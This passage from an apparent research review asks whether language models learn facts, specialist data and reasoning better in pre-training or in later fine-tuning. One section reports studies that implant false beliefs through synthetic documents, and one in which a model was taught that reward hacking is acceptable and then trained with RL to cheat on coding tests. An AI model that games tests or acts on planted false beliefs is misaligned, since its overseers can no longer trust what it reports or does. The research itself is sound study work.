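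Models can't always combine facts learned after pre-training with other facts. *Extractive Structures* always paired a new fact with a well-known one. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models failed completely to combine two new facts from separate fine-tuning documents unless they could write out the intermediate step. They had some success when the two facts appeared in the same documents.

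How pre-training stored the old knowledge matters too. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, gave arbitrary animal labels to the answers of 70 familiar relations, so that every European city, for example, became a "crab". They fine-tuned eleven models of 2 to 27 billion parameters on some examples of each relation and tested them on the rest. Models tended to do better on relations that a linear probe could read more accurately from their activity before fine-tuning, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 within each model. Probe accuracy predicted performance better than whether the model could recall the original fact. The result is only a correlation, but it extends the biography finding to real models and real knowledge: some facts that a model can state are of little use for learning new ones.

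### Implanting facts with thousands of documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning shows a model a new fact in many more contexts. Another language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that assume a claim is true, and researchers train the target model on them as if they were web pages. The researchers often use false claims to be sure that the model didn't learn them in pre-training.

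Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which had already been post-trained. For each claim, they trained the model on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens, plus as many ordinary web documents. They say a model "believes" a claim if it uses the claim in related tasks, defends it when challenged and represents it internally as it does true statements.

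The implanted claims affected much more than answers to direct questions. A model trained on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the higher temperature in code for a smart oven and in estimates of a bakery's maintenance budget. The researchers then told the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked the models to find errors in text containing the claim, and had another model argue against them over four turns. Whether a claim survived these tests depended mostly on how plausible it was to begin with.

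| Kind of claim | Example | Under challenge | Could a probe tell it from true facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS | Mostly survived | No |
| False event from before that date | A golfer turned down a move to a rival tour | Mostly survived | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Mostly survived | Yes |
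| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often collapsed | Yes |

The model taught a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. Stating a false claim in the prompt worked well in ordinary use but often failed when the claim was challenged. The probe results come from a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, and don't necessarily show that it disbelieved what it was taught. Synthetic documents use words suggesting surprise more often than web text does, and the probe may have detected a difference like that.

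Letting a 32-billion-parameter model reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, did not consistently weaken the implanted claims. Across several model families of 1 to 72 billion parameters, the claims were at least as firmly established in larger models as in smaller ones. Few other results on late learning come from models well above 8 billion parameters.

The method has side effects. Models trained only on the synthetic documents tended to bring up the implanted subject in unrelated conversations. Mixing in web text and marking the documents with a special prefix reduced this. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 10,000 documents about one false claim kept its scores on general benchmarks but got worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones.

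None of these tests checks what happens when training continues. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 200 million tokens of documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a test to get a high score) as acceptable. The model passed the usual tests of belief. But when they then used RL to teach it to cheat on coding problems, it started misbehaving in unrelated situations, as models that regard cheating as wrong do. It scored worse than models that had learned to cheat without seeing the documents. Stating in the prompt during RL that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the problem. Documents that linked cheating to ethical views previously unconnected with it did have the intended effect on later behaviour. As with the law of gravity, late training could add a connection more easily than it could override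 one from pre-training.

### Variety and volume against timing

Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of variety by changing the number of different prompts used to generate a fixed total of 40,000 documents. With the fewest prompts, the documents were all paraphrases of one description. More variety made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its use of the claim in related tasks. Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar effect with shuffled biographies, but Slocum and colleagues used a far larger model that had already been post-trained, so the benefit of variety doesn't depend on the stage of training.

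The amount of training text also mattered. The model usually began to adopt a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and obvious falsehoods needed more. *SPA* (2026), which taught models the content of Wikipedia passages, found that five synthetic rewrites per passage gave 58.2% accuracy on questions and that 27 rewrites gave higher accuracy.

Ordinary fine-tuning may be weak partly because developers usually train only on the assistant's replies in SFT. When Slocum and colleagues did this with synthetic conversations, it instilled claims less effectively than training on documents. Training on both sides of the conversation worked as well as training on documents.

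*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) most clearly separates the effect of when facts are taught from the effect of how varied their wording is. Most of the work used a pre-trained model with 410 million parameters. One copy learned 1,000 invented capitals in five forms, including questions and short commands, while another learned the same capitals only as plain statements. Both copies then trained identically on 1,000 new capitals, all given as plain statements. Each could complete statements of the new capitals about 99% of the time. When the request was a list entry ending in a colon, a form neither copy had seen, the copy with varied practice got 97.7% right and the other got 0.0%.

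Training the second copy four times as long on the new facts left its accuracy at zero. It had stored the facts, though, since replacing its internal state just before the answer with the one that a plain statement produces raised accuracy on list entries to 96.3%. Practice with varied requests about currencies, or even about wrong capitals, also helped a great deal. A new fact could therefore be taught late and in a single form, as long as the model had practised the right ways of retrieving such facts. All of this practice also took place after pre-training. It didn't carry over to every new wording, and accuracy stayed below 25% on two forms that shared no pair of adjacent tokens with the practice forms.

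Variety and volume explain most of these results better than timing does, but timing still matters. Obvious falsehoods are hard to teach after pre-training, which shows that earlier learning limits what later learning can do. None of these experiments gave the same varied documents to one model during pre-training and to another afterwards, and then trained both on something unrelated. The music experiment by Feng, Ghosal and colleagues came close and favoured early exposure, but it didn't test recall of facts. Facts learned early can also fade. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) cites an experiment in which models learned invented facts a little with each exposure during pre-training, then partly forgot them.

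A more practical reason to teach facts early is the amount of text needed to add them later. At the lower figure of 1 million tokens per claim, implanting 100,000 separate facts would take 100 billion tokens, as much as all of Olmo 3's mid-training. True facts that fit what a model already knows would probably need fewer. Even so, the web already has many differently worded accounts of anything widely discussed, and pre-training uses them without anyone having to write them.

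## Is specialist data worth more during pre-training?

The web has little text on symbolic music or formal proofs and nothing from a company's private records. A developer who wants a model to do well in such a field may have only a few hundred million tokens of specialist data, and usually saves them for fine-tuning. Specialised pre-training instead mixes this data into general text from the start, repeats it many times and then fine-tunes on it as usual.

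### Mixing specialist data in from the start

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* is the fullest test of this idea. It comes from DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation for pre-training and so gains if the answer is yes. The company's researchers pre-trained models with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. A share δ of those tokens (0, 0.1, 1, 2 or 5%) came from one of three specialist sets, and the rest came from general web text. The specialist sets covered chemistry, symbolic music (tunes written as text) and mathematical proofs, and each had about 300 million tokens. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on its specialist set alone until the loss on held-out text of the same kind stopped falling.

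The number of passes E that a model makes through the specialist data during pre-training is:

E = T × δ / |D|

Here T is the number of pre-training tokens and |D| is the size of the specialist set. A 5% mix gives 200 billion × 0.05 / 300 million, or about 33 passes over the set. A 2% mix gives about 13, and a 0.1% mix gives less than one.

The models with early exposure therefore saw many more specialist tokens, whereas token counts were equal in the music experiment by Feng, Ghosal and colleagues. But the fine-tuning-only models could also repeat the specialist data without limit, and the researchers stopped training them only when further passes made them worse. This experiment tests which schedule gets the most out of a fixed amount of text, which is the practical problem when data is scarce.

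| Specialist set | Reduction in loss after fine-tuning | Saving in pre-training tokens | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic music | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |

The token saving is how much less pre-training the mixed models needed to match the best loss of the models trained only on general text. It looks more impressive than the first column because loss falls slowly late in training, so a small improvement in loss saves many tokens.

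The last column compares early mixing with tripling the size of the model. 133% means that the small mixed model beat the large one by a third of the original gap. DatologyAI wrongly summarizes this as beating the larger model "by 33%". Dividing the first column by the last suggests that tripling the size reduced the loss on proofs by only about 1.1%, compared with 2.5% on music and 3.5% on chemistry. The small model overtook the large one on proofs partly because size helped so little there.

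A 2% mix of specialist data raised accuracy on four-option multiple-choice tests by up to 6 percentage points in mathematics and up to 4 in music theory. The researchers reported each model's most accurate fine-tuning run, so both groups' scores are somewhat inflated.

Early mixing also reduced forgetting. Mixes of up to 5% barely changed the loss on general text at the end of pre-training, though a 10% mix raised it noticeably. After fine-tuning, the models pre-trained with specialist data had lower loss on both general text and the specialist set. They had less to learn during fine-tuning, so they needed smaller updates.

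### Why the surrounding text helps

A model overfits when it lowers its training loss by memorising details that don't recur in new text. In DatologyAI's fine-tuning runs, the loss on held-out specialist text started to rise after about five passes through the training data. Yet a model that had already made 33 passes through the music data during pre-training overfitted less in fine-tuning than one that hadn't trained on it before.

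The likely reason is dilution. When specialist text makes up 5% of the mix, each specialist passage repeats only once every 6 billion tokens. Most updates in between improve the prediction of general text, and they tend to undo any change that only helps the model memorize that passage. In fine-tuning, the same passage repeats every 300 million tokens, with only similar text in between.

Feng and colleagues give a different explanation, based on a two-layer linear network in which two weights multiply to give the strength of each feature. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the other, so a feature whose two weights are both zero never starts to grow. If pre-training contains no specialist data, the features that matter only for that data stay at zero, and post-training can lower its loss only by distorting features that general text also uses. Later fine-tuning distorts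 those shared features again, and the model forgets what it learned. If a fraction α of the specialist data goes into pre-training and a feature has strength β in that data, the feature's effective strength is αβ, so a small fraction is enough when β is large.

The spare neuron in Boursier and Flammarion's proof could learn late because its weights were close to zero but not exactly zero. In these toy networks, weights at exactly zero make late learning impossible. A real model is unlikely to have many such weights, so the linear result is better evidence that late learning is slow than that it is impossible. The benefit of early exposure also appeared at 1 billion parameters, and when the post-training data taught the model to follow instructions.

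If general text prevents overfitting, adding it to fine-tuning might have the same effect. DatologyAI tested this with the music set, replaying general text as 0, 10 or 20% of the fine-tuning data. Replay slowed overfitting, but a model that had also seen music data in pre-training, with no replay, still beat one that saw it only in fine-tuning, with 10% replay. But the fine-tuning data was still at least 80% music, so general text diluted it far less than in pre-training.

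Replay does a better job of protecting general knowledge. In 1,500 fine-tuning runs with models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, found that making general text just 1% of the data was enough to prevent most forgetting. They fitted this formula:

general loss after fine-tuning = general loss before + A × D^β / ((1 + B × p) × N)^α + E

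D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, p the share of general text and N the number of parameters. The other letters are constants that depend on the subject. For scientific papers, B is 544 and α is 0.74, so replay with p at 1% protects the model as much as making it 6.4 times larger would. This cuts the main forgetting term to about a quarter. Replay usually had little effect on the specialist loss, though it sometimes lowered that loss when there was very little fine-tuning data.

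### How many passes are too many

Repeating a small dataset eventually does harm even when general text surrounds it. DatologyAI's researchers fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from the amount of training, to the point where this happens. They split the loss on held-out specialist text into two parts:

test loss = (A × T^b + C) + G × T^g

The part in brackets is the loss on the specialist training text. It keeps falling, so b is negative. The last term is the gap between training loss and test loss, which keeps growing, so g is positive. Test loss is lowest when the two effects cancel out, at:

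T* = (A × |b| / (G × g))^(1/(g + |b|))

Each exponent is a weighted average of one value for specialist text and another for general text. For example, g = δ × g_specialist + (1 − δ) × g_general, where g_specialist is positive and g_general is negative. More specialist text therefore makes the gap grow faster.

The law has 12 fitted constants, and the researchers chose the form of some terms to match their curves, so a good fit is weak evidence for it, and its forecasts are better evidence. When fitted to mixes of 5% and below, it predicted that a 10% mix would start to overfit at around 70 billion tokens, after 23 passes over the specialist data. When fitted to runs of up to 120 billion tokens, it predicted that a 2% mix would overtake a 5% mix at around 280 billion, after 47 passes in the 5% mix. Both predictions were close to the measured results.

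Apple researchers studied the same trade-off on a larger scale. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, ran more than 2,000 pre-training runs, with models of 101 to 805 million parameters, mixing scarce data such as German or mathematics with plentiful general text. The best number of passes reached 15 to 20, compared with the usual advice of about four when a developer repeats the entire training set. In their formula, r passes through D tokens are worth:

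D × (1 + r₁ × (1 − e^(−(r−1)/r₁)))

The constant r₁ sets how quickly repeated data loses its value. If r₁ were 5, two passes over the same data would be worth 1.9 passes over fresh data, and 20 passes would be worth 5.9. The results show how much repetition pre-training can tolerate, but they don't test whether early exposure works better than late exposure, because these models had no fine-tuning stage.

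Finding more data of nearly the same kind can be better than repeating the best of it. When Sedova and colleagues filtered web text by quality, a model trained on the top 10% reached a loss of 2.33 after 30 billion tokens. A model trained on the top 1%, which it had to repeat more often, reached 2.80. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues selected web documents that resembled benchmark examples. Training on a standard filtered corpus took 2.1 times as much computing to reach the same performance.

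Studies disagree somewhat on whether larger models tolerate more repetition. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, kept the specialist set at 100 million tokens and found that larger models generally did best with fewer passes. With 520 million parameters and mathematical text, 8 passes beat 16 in all 12 paired runs and took half as many tokens. Specialist text made up 80% of their training data, far more than in a normal pre-training run. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, increased both total training tokens and specialist data in proportion to parameter count. They found that the best number of passes rose slightly with model size. It was about 5 for mathematics and lower for code, Wikipedia and medicine.

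The disagreement is mostly about which data grows with the model. A larger model memorises a fixed dataset sooner, but it can tolerate repetition if the data grows too. A company with 300 million tokens of its own records has a fixed dataset, but the general text mixed with it can keep growing.

That creates a problem for very large runs. Over Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pre-training tokens, 33 passes through a 300-million-token set would make up less than 0.2% of the data. Li and colleagues cite work suggesting that models may not learn knowledge-dense material at all below some minimum share. Mid-training avoids this, because making specialist text 5% of a 100-billion-token mix gives 17 passes while still mixing it with general text. Developers already repeat their best general data. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues set repetition rates separately for 24 topics, and in their example they discarded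 the bottom 40% of web text by quality and used the top 5% seven times.

### When it is better to wait

DatologyAI's own experiments show that early mixing isn't always best, and that it helps less when general pre-training already covers the subject. The researchers trained 160-million-parameter models on English and Japanese web text, with translated sentence pairs as the specialist data. Cutting the Japanese share of the web text from 10% to 0.1% raised the gain from early mixing from about 2% to 5%. Standard measures of similarity between datasets predicted this change well, but they failed to rank chemistry, music and proofs correctly. Only the loss after ordinary fine-tuning ranked them correctly. A developer might therefore have to fine-tune first to find out whether early mixing would have been worthwhile.

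The size of the specialist set also matters. With 3 or 30 million tokens of music, early mixing helped at 40 billion pre-training tokens, but the benefit shrank or became a loss at 120 billion or more. Even a 0.1% mix repeats a 3-million-token set 67 times over 200 billion pre-training tokens. For the 30-million-token set, it worked better to pre-train on general text for 180 billion tokens and then add a 1% mix for the last 20 billion, which repeats the set about 7 times. With the same late mix, the model still overfitted the 3-million-token set.

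The best share of specialist data also shrinks as pre-training gets longer. For music, a 10% share was best below 30 billion tokens, but 2% was best past 240 billion. At every length the researchers tried, adding the 300-million-token set in some proportion worked better than leaving it out. The gain also grew with model size, from 300 million parameters to 3 billion, the largest size they tested.

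Separate experiments suggest that part of the advantage of pre-training comes from how training ends. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained models with 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens, including only 4 million distinct specialist tokens. They compared ordinary fine-tuning, in which the learning rate falls almost to zero before a new stage begins with a fresh optimiser, with a single continuous run that put the specialist data last, while the learning rate was falling. They measured each improvement by how many times more specialist data ordinary fine-tuning would have needed to reach the same loss.

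| Change | Compared with | Code | Mathematics | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One continuous run, specialist data last | Ordinary fine-tuning | 9.92 | 6.37 | 2.77 |
| The same, with general text mixed into the last part | Continuous run | 1.53 | 1.85 | 2.06 |
| The same, with the option of using some specialist data earlier | Continuous run | 1.53 | 2.49 | 4.80 |

For all three subjects, the continuous run brought a larger gain than moving data earlier. Earlier exposure added a factor of about 1.3 in mathematics and 2.3 in instruction following, but nothing in code. Based on DatologyAI's finding about overlap, code should have gained the most, because the general text excluded it. The tiny specialist sets may explain the discrepancy, since DatologyAI also found early mixing less useful when data was very scarce.

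Developers who download a finished model can't continue its original training run, but they can add replay. When Kotha and Liang fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama models, replay raised accuracy by 2% on a Basque question-answering test and by up to 4.5% in web navigation.

Enriching only the end of pre-training is an older idea. Blakeney, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Does your data spark joy?*, pre-trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens. For the last 200 billion, they dropped the least filtered web text and raised specialist data from 7% to 35% of the mix and code from 22% to 35%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 35.7% to 42.6%. Scores rose from 14.7% to 23.0% on school mathematics problems and from 17.2% to 23.4% on programming, while general language understanding fell by 1.4 points. MMLU peaked when the enriched stretch covered the last 10%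 of training, but mathematics and code were still improving at 30%.

When an enriched last 10% of pre-training had its mathematical data removed, the model scored 11.4% on school mathematics, worse than with no enrichment.

Blakeney and colleagues argue from the peak in MMLU that using the enriched mix throughout would give a worse general model, but they didn't train such a model. Their enriched model also saw about 127 billion specialist tokens, compared with 72 billion for the original, so some of the gain comes from quantity. Even then, it had not completed one full pass through the specialist data, so overfitting was not much of a threat and DatologyAI's main reason for starting early doesn't apply. The two results are compatible, because plentiful specialist data can be saved for the end of pre-training, while a few hundred million tokens may do more good spread through it, at least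 in small models.

### When the extra training pays for itself

DatologyAI's commercial argument is that a small model with early specialist training can replace a larger fine-tuned one that costs more to run. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per parameter per token and running a model takes two. Pre-training 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens therefore takes 1.2 × 10²¹ operations. Generating a token with a 1-billion-parameter model instead of a 3-billion-parameter one saves 4 × 10⁹ operations, so the savings would offset the extra training after roughly 300 billion tokens. DatologyAI's own estimate is about 1 trillion tokens, or a billion answers of 1,000 tokens each.

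Even that figure assumes that the two models are equally good, but in these experiments the small model matched the large one only on proofs. The large model was also a weak baseline, because it was trained on just 200 billion tokens of general text. A company that chooses fine-tuning can start from a free model such as Olmo 3, which was trained on up to 30 times as many. DatologyAI's case for retraining would be much stronger if its small models had beaten a model like that.

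## Does reasoning data have to come early?

Reasoning data is plentiful, unlike specialist data, which is often scarce. It consists of questions with worked solutions, and strong models can write it in bulk, so a large developer may have hundreds of billions of tokens of it. The developer can mix this data into pre-training, add it near the end or save it for post-training. The best-known case for mixing it in is *Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter, Prabhumoye et al., 2025), a paper from NVIDIA and three universities. It argues that reasoning data in pre-training lays a foundation that later fine-tuning can't fully replace.

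### Four models from scratch

Akter and colleagues trained four models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each. One saw only general text, which already included some mathematics and code. The other three took 20% of their tokens from reasoning data:

- The first used a broad set of 336 billion tokens on mathematics, code, science and general questions, with answers averaging about 550 tokens.
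- The second used a small set of 1.2 million examples, with solutions by strong models that averaged more than 10,000 tokens.
- The third used both sets.

All four models then went through SFT on 4.8 million reasoning samples. Only the general-text model and the model that had been trained on both sets went through RL.

| Reasoning data in pre-training | After pre-training | After SFT on the small set | After RL |
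|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 | 37.9 |
| None, with twice as much SFT data | n/a | 34.0 | n/a |
| Small set of long solutions | 55.0 | 37.3 | n/a |
| Broad set of short answers | 64.1 | 46.7 | n/a |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 | 56.7 |

The figures are average accuracies in per cent. Each column uses a different mix of benchmarks, so only comparisons within a column mean much.

The paper's headline comparison after SFT is 26.6 for the baseline against 35.9 for the models with early reasoning data. The 35.9 is an average over the three early models and three SFT sets, and the 26.6 seems to be the same kind of average for the baseline. With the small SFT set alone, the baseline scored 29.9, which is the right figure to compare with the other models' scores on that set.

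This changes the result of Akter and colleagues' "catch-up" test, in which they doubled the baseline's SFT data. They report a gain of 7.4 points, but measured against the 29.9 baseline, the gain is 4.1. Doubling the data also cut the gap to the weakest early model from 7.4 points to 3.3. With the doubled data, the baseline was slightly ahead of that model in science (40.7 against 40.0), not far behind in mathematics, and well behind in code (14.6 against 24.8). It was still 17 points behind the best early model.

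### Unequal amounts of reasoning data

Akter and colleagues ask whether early reasoning data is better when token counts are equal, but their experiments don't equalise them. The early models were trained on 200 billion tokens of reasoning data, a fifth of 1 trillion, in addition to the same SFT as the baseline. At 10,000 tokens per solution, the 4.8 million SFT samples come to about 50 billion tokens. The early models therefore had about five times as much reasoning data as the baseline, and more than twice as much as the baseline with doubled SFT. The small set contains only 1.2 million examples, so the doubled run probably repeated the same solutions more often, which is less useful than training on new ones.

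On the eight benchmarks that Akter and colleagues used after both SFT and RL, the advantage of early data lasted through RL but did not grow, although they say it keeps growing through post-training. The gap between the two models was 20.8 points after SFT and 18.7 after RL. RL raised the baseline from 36.1 to 37.9 and left the model with early data at about 57.

Part of the gap may come from what SFT did to the baseline. After SFT, the baseline scored 15.9% on GPQA, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions where guessing would give 25%. A model that scores well below chance is probably failing to finish its solutions or to give an answer in the expected form. RL raised the baseline's score to 28.2%, close to the early model's 31.7%. On MMLU, the broad knowledge test, RL lowered the baseline's score from 52.1% to 41.1% and barely changed the early model's. Early practice with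 worked solutions may have made the model more stable when post-training pushed it to write very long ones. That stability would be useful, but it is different from a reasoning ability that the baseline lacks.

The experiment shows that an 8-billion-parameter model benefits a great deal from 200 billion tokens of varied worked problems, and that SFT on a typical scale doesn't make up for leaving them out. But no model received those tokens at the end of pre-training, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have helped less there. It also covered only one model size.

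### Broad data early, long solutions late

Akter and colleagues recommend different reasoning data for each stage. Models pre-trained on the broad set scored 9.1 points higher than those pre-trained on the small one, and the gap was similar after every model had SFT on the small set. Combining the two sets in pre-training did not change the average score before SFT, but raised it by 4.3 points after SFT. In the music experiment by Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, too, a difference that did not show in a test straight after training appeared later.

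The ranking reversed in SFT. The three early models averaged 45.0 after fine-tuning on the small set, 31.5 after the broad set and 31.2 after the two combined. In mathematics, early models fine-tuned on the broad set scored 32.3, while the baseline fine-tuned on the small set scored 42.8. A poor choice of SFT data therefore erased the benefit of 200 billion early tokens. Doubling the amount of broad SFT data left the average almost unchanged and lowered the mathematics score from 28.4 to 23.5.

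"Quality" here seems to mean mostly length. When the researchers kept only the answers in the broad set longer than 4,096 tokens, about 2% of the set, the average score rose from 32.8 to 42.7 and mathematics from 28.4 to 61.0, but instruction following fell from 57.6 to 39.9. A model just trained on answers of 550 tokens will tend to give short answers, and hard mathematics problems need long ones. This fits the view that SFT mostly sets how a model uses abilities it already has. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training* (2026) points to a related cause. The SFT loss pushes a model to give some probability to every kind of answer in the data, so if many examples are weak, the model learns to produce weak answers too.

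The experiments behind both halves of the recommendation can't separate the effects of variety and quality from the effect of the amount of text. In pre-training, 200 billion tokens would be about 16 passes through the small set but less than one through the broad set, so the comparison mixes variety with repetition. In SFT, the same number of samples contains about 18 times as many tokens if they come from the small set. Broad data early and long solutions late may still be good advice.

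### Matching the tokens

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to a fair test of timing in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*. They trained models with 150 million parameters for 10,000 steps, drawing 20% of each model's tokens from a set of worked mathematics problems and the rest from mathematical web pages. They varied only when the worked problems were introduced. Models that started them later saw the same amount in fewer steps, so the problems made up a larger share of the mix during those steps.

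| Steps before reasoning data began | Its share of the mix from then on | Loss on school mathematics solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.744 |
| 2,000 | 25% | 1.754 |
| 4,000 | 33% | 1.771 |
| 6,000 | 50% | 1.853 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 2.411 |

Huang and colleagues recommend including reasoning data from the beginning of training, and starting later never gave better results in their experiments. But waiting until 40% of training was over raised the loss by only 1.5%. The loss rose much more when the model trained on only reasoning data for its last 2,000 steps. In another experiment, with the total fixed at 10 billion tokens, a 20% share of reasoning data gave the lowest loss, 1.608. Reasoning data alone gave 7.513, because the model repeated the same 277 million tokens about 36 times and overfitted. This suggests that starting late hurt mostly because the model stopped seeing other text,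 as in DatologyAI's experiments on specialist data.

Ordinary SFT also has no surrounding text, so this result suggests that SFT is a poor place for large amounts of reasoning data. It is weaker evidence about mid-training, where developers can keep reasoning data at 20% or 30% of the mix. The models were tiny and were measured on loss rather than correct answers. None of them had SFT or RL afterwards, so the experiment can't show whether the effects of early reasoning data last longer.

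Huang and colleagues also worked out how much reasoning data to use, since every worked solution takes space from plain facts. In their simplified setting, a model learns many small facts, each saying which state follows from another. Every fact appears on its own, but only a fraction p of them also appear inside worked chains of L steps. They then test the model on using the remaining facts in a chain. For a simplified transformer with many facts, the best weight to give the single facts is approximately:

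β = 1 / (2 − z + √(z² − z + 1)), where z = L × p

The weight rises from one-third towards two-thirds as z grows. If chains cover 70% of the facts, it is 0.54 for two-step chains and 0.60 for four-step ones. Longer reasoning therefore calls for more plain facts. The proposed explanation is that longer chains take up more of the training budget, leaving less for the facts that no chain contains. In the experiments on mathematical text, the best share of reasoning data rose when more distinct examples were available, so no single share is right in every case.

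### Learning to correct mistakes

*How to Learn From Mistakes on Grade-School Math Problems* (2024), by Allen-Zhu and three colleagues, directly compares teaching a more specific skill early with teaching it late. The skill is correcting a mistake in the middle of a solution. These experiments are the basis for the claim that basic skills are hard to add after pre-training. A program generated the problems, so each solution step was known to be right or wrong. Training problems needed up to 15 operations in one set and 21 in another, and the hardest test problems needed 23 and 32, respectively.

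In the ordinary training data, every solution was correct. In the "retry" data, some steps began with a quantity that the model couldn't work out yet, followed by a marker meaning "go back" and then the right step. With the same number of training tokens, retry data with a 50% chance of a mistake at each step raised accuracy on one group of 23-operation problems from 78% to 94%. When the chance was 20%, the trained model went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, so it had not learned to make mistakes on purpose.

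Detecting mistakes was much easier than fixing them. A model trained only on correct solutions already contained the information needed to detect an error, and a very small adjustment could extract it with 99% accuracy. But when the model randomly resampled a step after the detector found an error, its accuracy on a set of 23-operation problems rose only from 78% to about 80%.

The researchers then tried to teach correction to a model that had trained only on correct solutions. Most of these attempts used LoRA, a cheap method that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. These are the results with a 20% error rate, averaged over all tests:

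| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pre-training on correct solutions only | 91.8% |
| The same, then LoRA on retry data | 85.2–92.9% |
| The same, then full fine-tuning on as many tokens of retry data | 96.9% |
| Pre-training on retry data from the start | 96.2% |

LoRA fine-tuning failed even though it ran for about as long as pre-training. Full fine-tuning succeeded, but it doubled the total number of training tokens. Allen-Zhu and colleagues report that it had no significant advantage over pre-training on retry data for the same total number of tokens, and they conclude that retry data belongs in pre-training.

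The table supports the narrower conclusion that restricting the weights blocked learning, since late training taught the skill when all the weights could change and there was plenty of data. This is a good reason not to rely on LoRA for a new skill. It is also fair to argue that a developer who knows a model will need the skill can save tokens by teaching it early. But the table doesn't show that a finished model can't learn to correct itself.

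Ordinary pre-training may also supply some of this skill on its own. DeepSeek described reflection, in which a model reconsiders its own reasoning, as emerging from RL. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from the company Essential AI, tested for it earlier, in 40 snapshots from the pre-training of the open OLMo-2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers took correct worked solutions, introduced errors that led to a wrong answer, added the word "Wait," and let the model continue. In a second version, the faulty reasoning came from the model's own failed attempts.

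Across six problem sets, the model recovered at least once from someone else's mistake in 231 of the 240 combinations of snapshot and problem set, and at least once from its own mistake in 154. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the computing used in pre-training, with an average correlation of 0.76.

Requiring only one recovery is a very low standard, because some of the problem sets had thousands of questions. The researchers also counted any correct answer as reflection, even if the model ignored the faulty solution and started again. The trend with more pre-training is better evidence than the totals. It suggests that models can sometimes correct themselves when prompted before RL, and that RL makes them do so more often. The prompt helped a lot, though, because the added "Wait," signaled that something might be wrong.

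### Preparing a finished model for reinforcement learning

RL needs a base model that already makes some attempts worth rewarding. In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that the same RL on mathematics problems greatly improved Alibaba's Qwen2.5 but hardly improved Meta's Llama 3.2, though both models had 3 billion parameters. Llama tended to write a final answer immediately and then repeat itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit.

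The researchers suspected a difference in pre-training and tried to correct it by training the finished Llama models further. In trial runs of 20 billion tokens, carefully rewritten mathematical web pages made later RL much more effective, while FineMath, a common alternative, helped only slightly. Adding long worked solutions as 10% of the mix helped more, but it also made RL unstable, with sudden drops in accuracy and answers that kept getting longer.

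More mid-training led to better results after RL, even when it did not raise the base model's scores. Snapshots taken after 70 billion and 100 billion tokens of mid-training did about equally well on ordinary tests before RL, but the 100-billion-token snapshot did better after it. Akter and colleagues found the same kind of hidden benefit when they combined their two reasoning datasets.

The final recipe used 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, followed by 20 billion at a falling learning rate. Questions and solutions made up 30% of the tokens in the second stage. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model's score on school mathematics rose from 30.5% to between 56% and 64%, depending on the type of solutions in that stage. After RL, the version trained on long solutions matched Qwen2.5 of the same size.

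This is the best evidence against the strongest reading of *Front-Loading Reasoning*. After pre-training, the Llama models received 220 billion tokens of reasoning-rich text, about as much as the early models in the NVIDIA experiment received during pre-training, and they caught up with Qwen2.5, which responded well to RL from the start. The evidence is limited because no model received the same text earlier, Alibaba has not disclosed what Qwen2.5 trained on, and the researchers ran RL only on models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. A typical SFT stage also uses far fewer than 220 billion tokens, so the result supports late pre-training rather than light fine-tuning.

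Researchers can more easily test how little early exposure RL needs when they control all of the data. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic word problems. Most had one kind of setting, such as animals in a zoo, and needed between 2 and 20 operations. A small share had a different setting and needed only 2 operations. They then applied RL using problems of every length in both settings.

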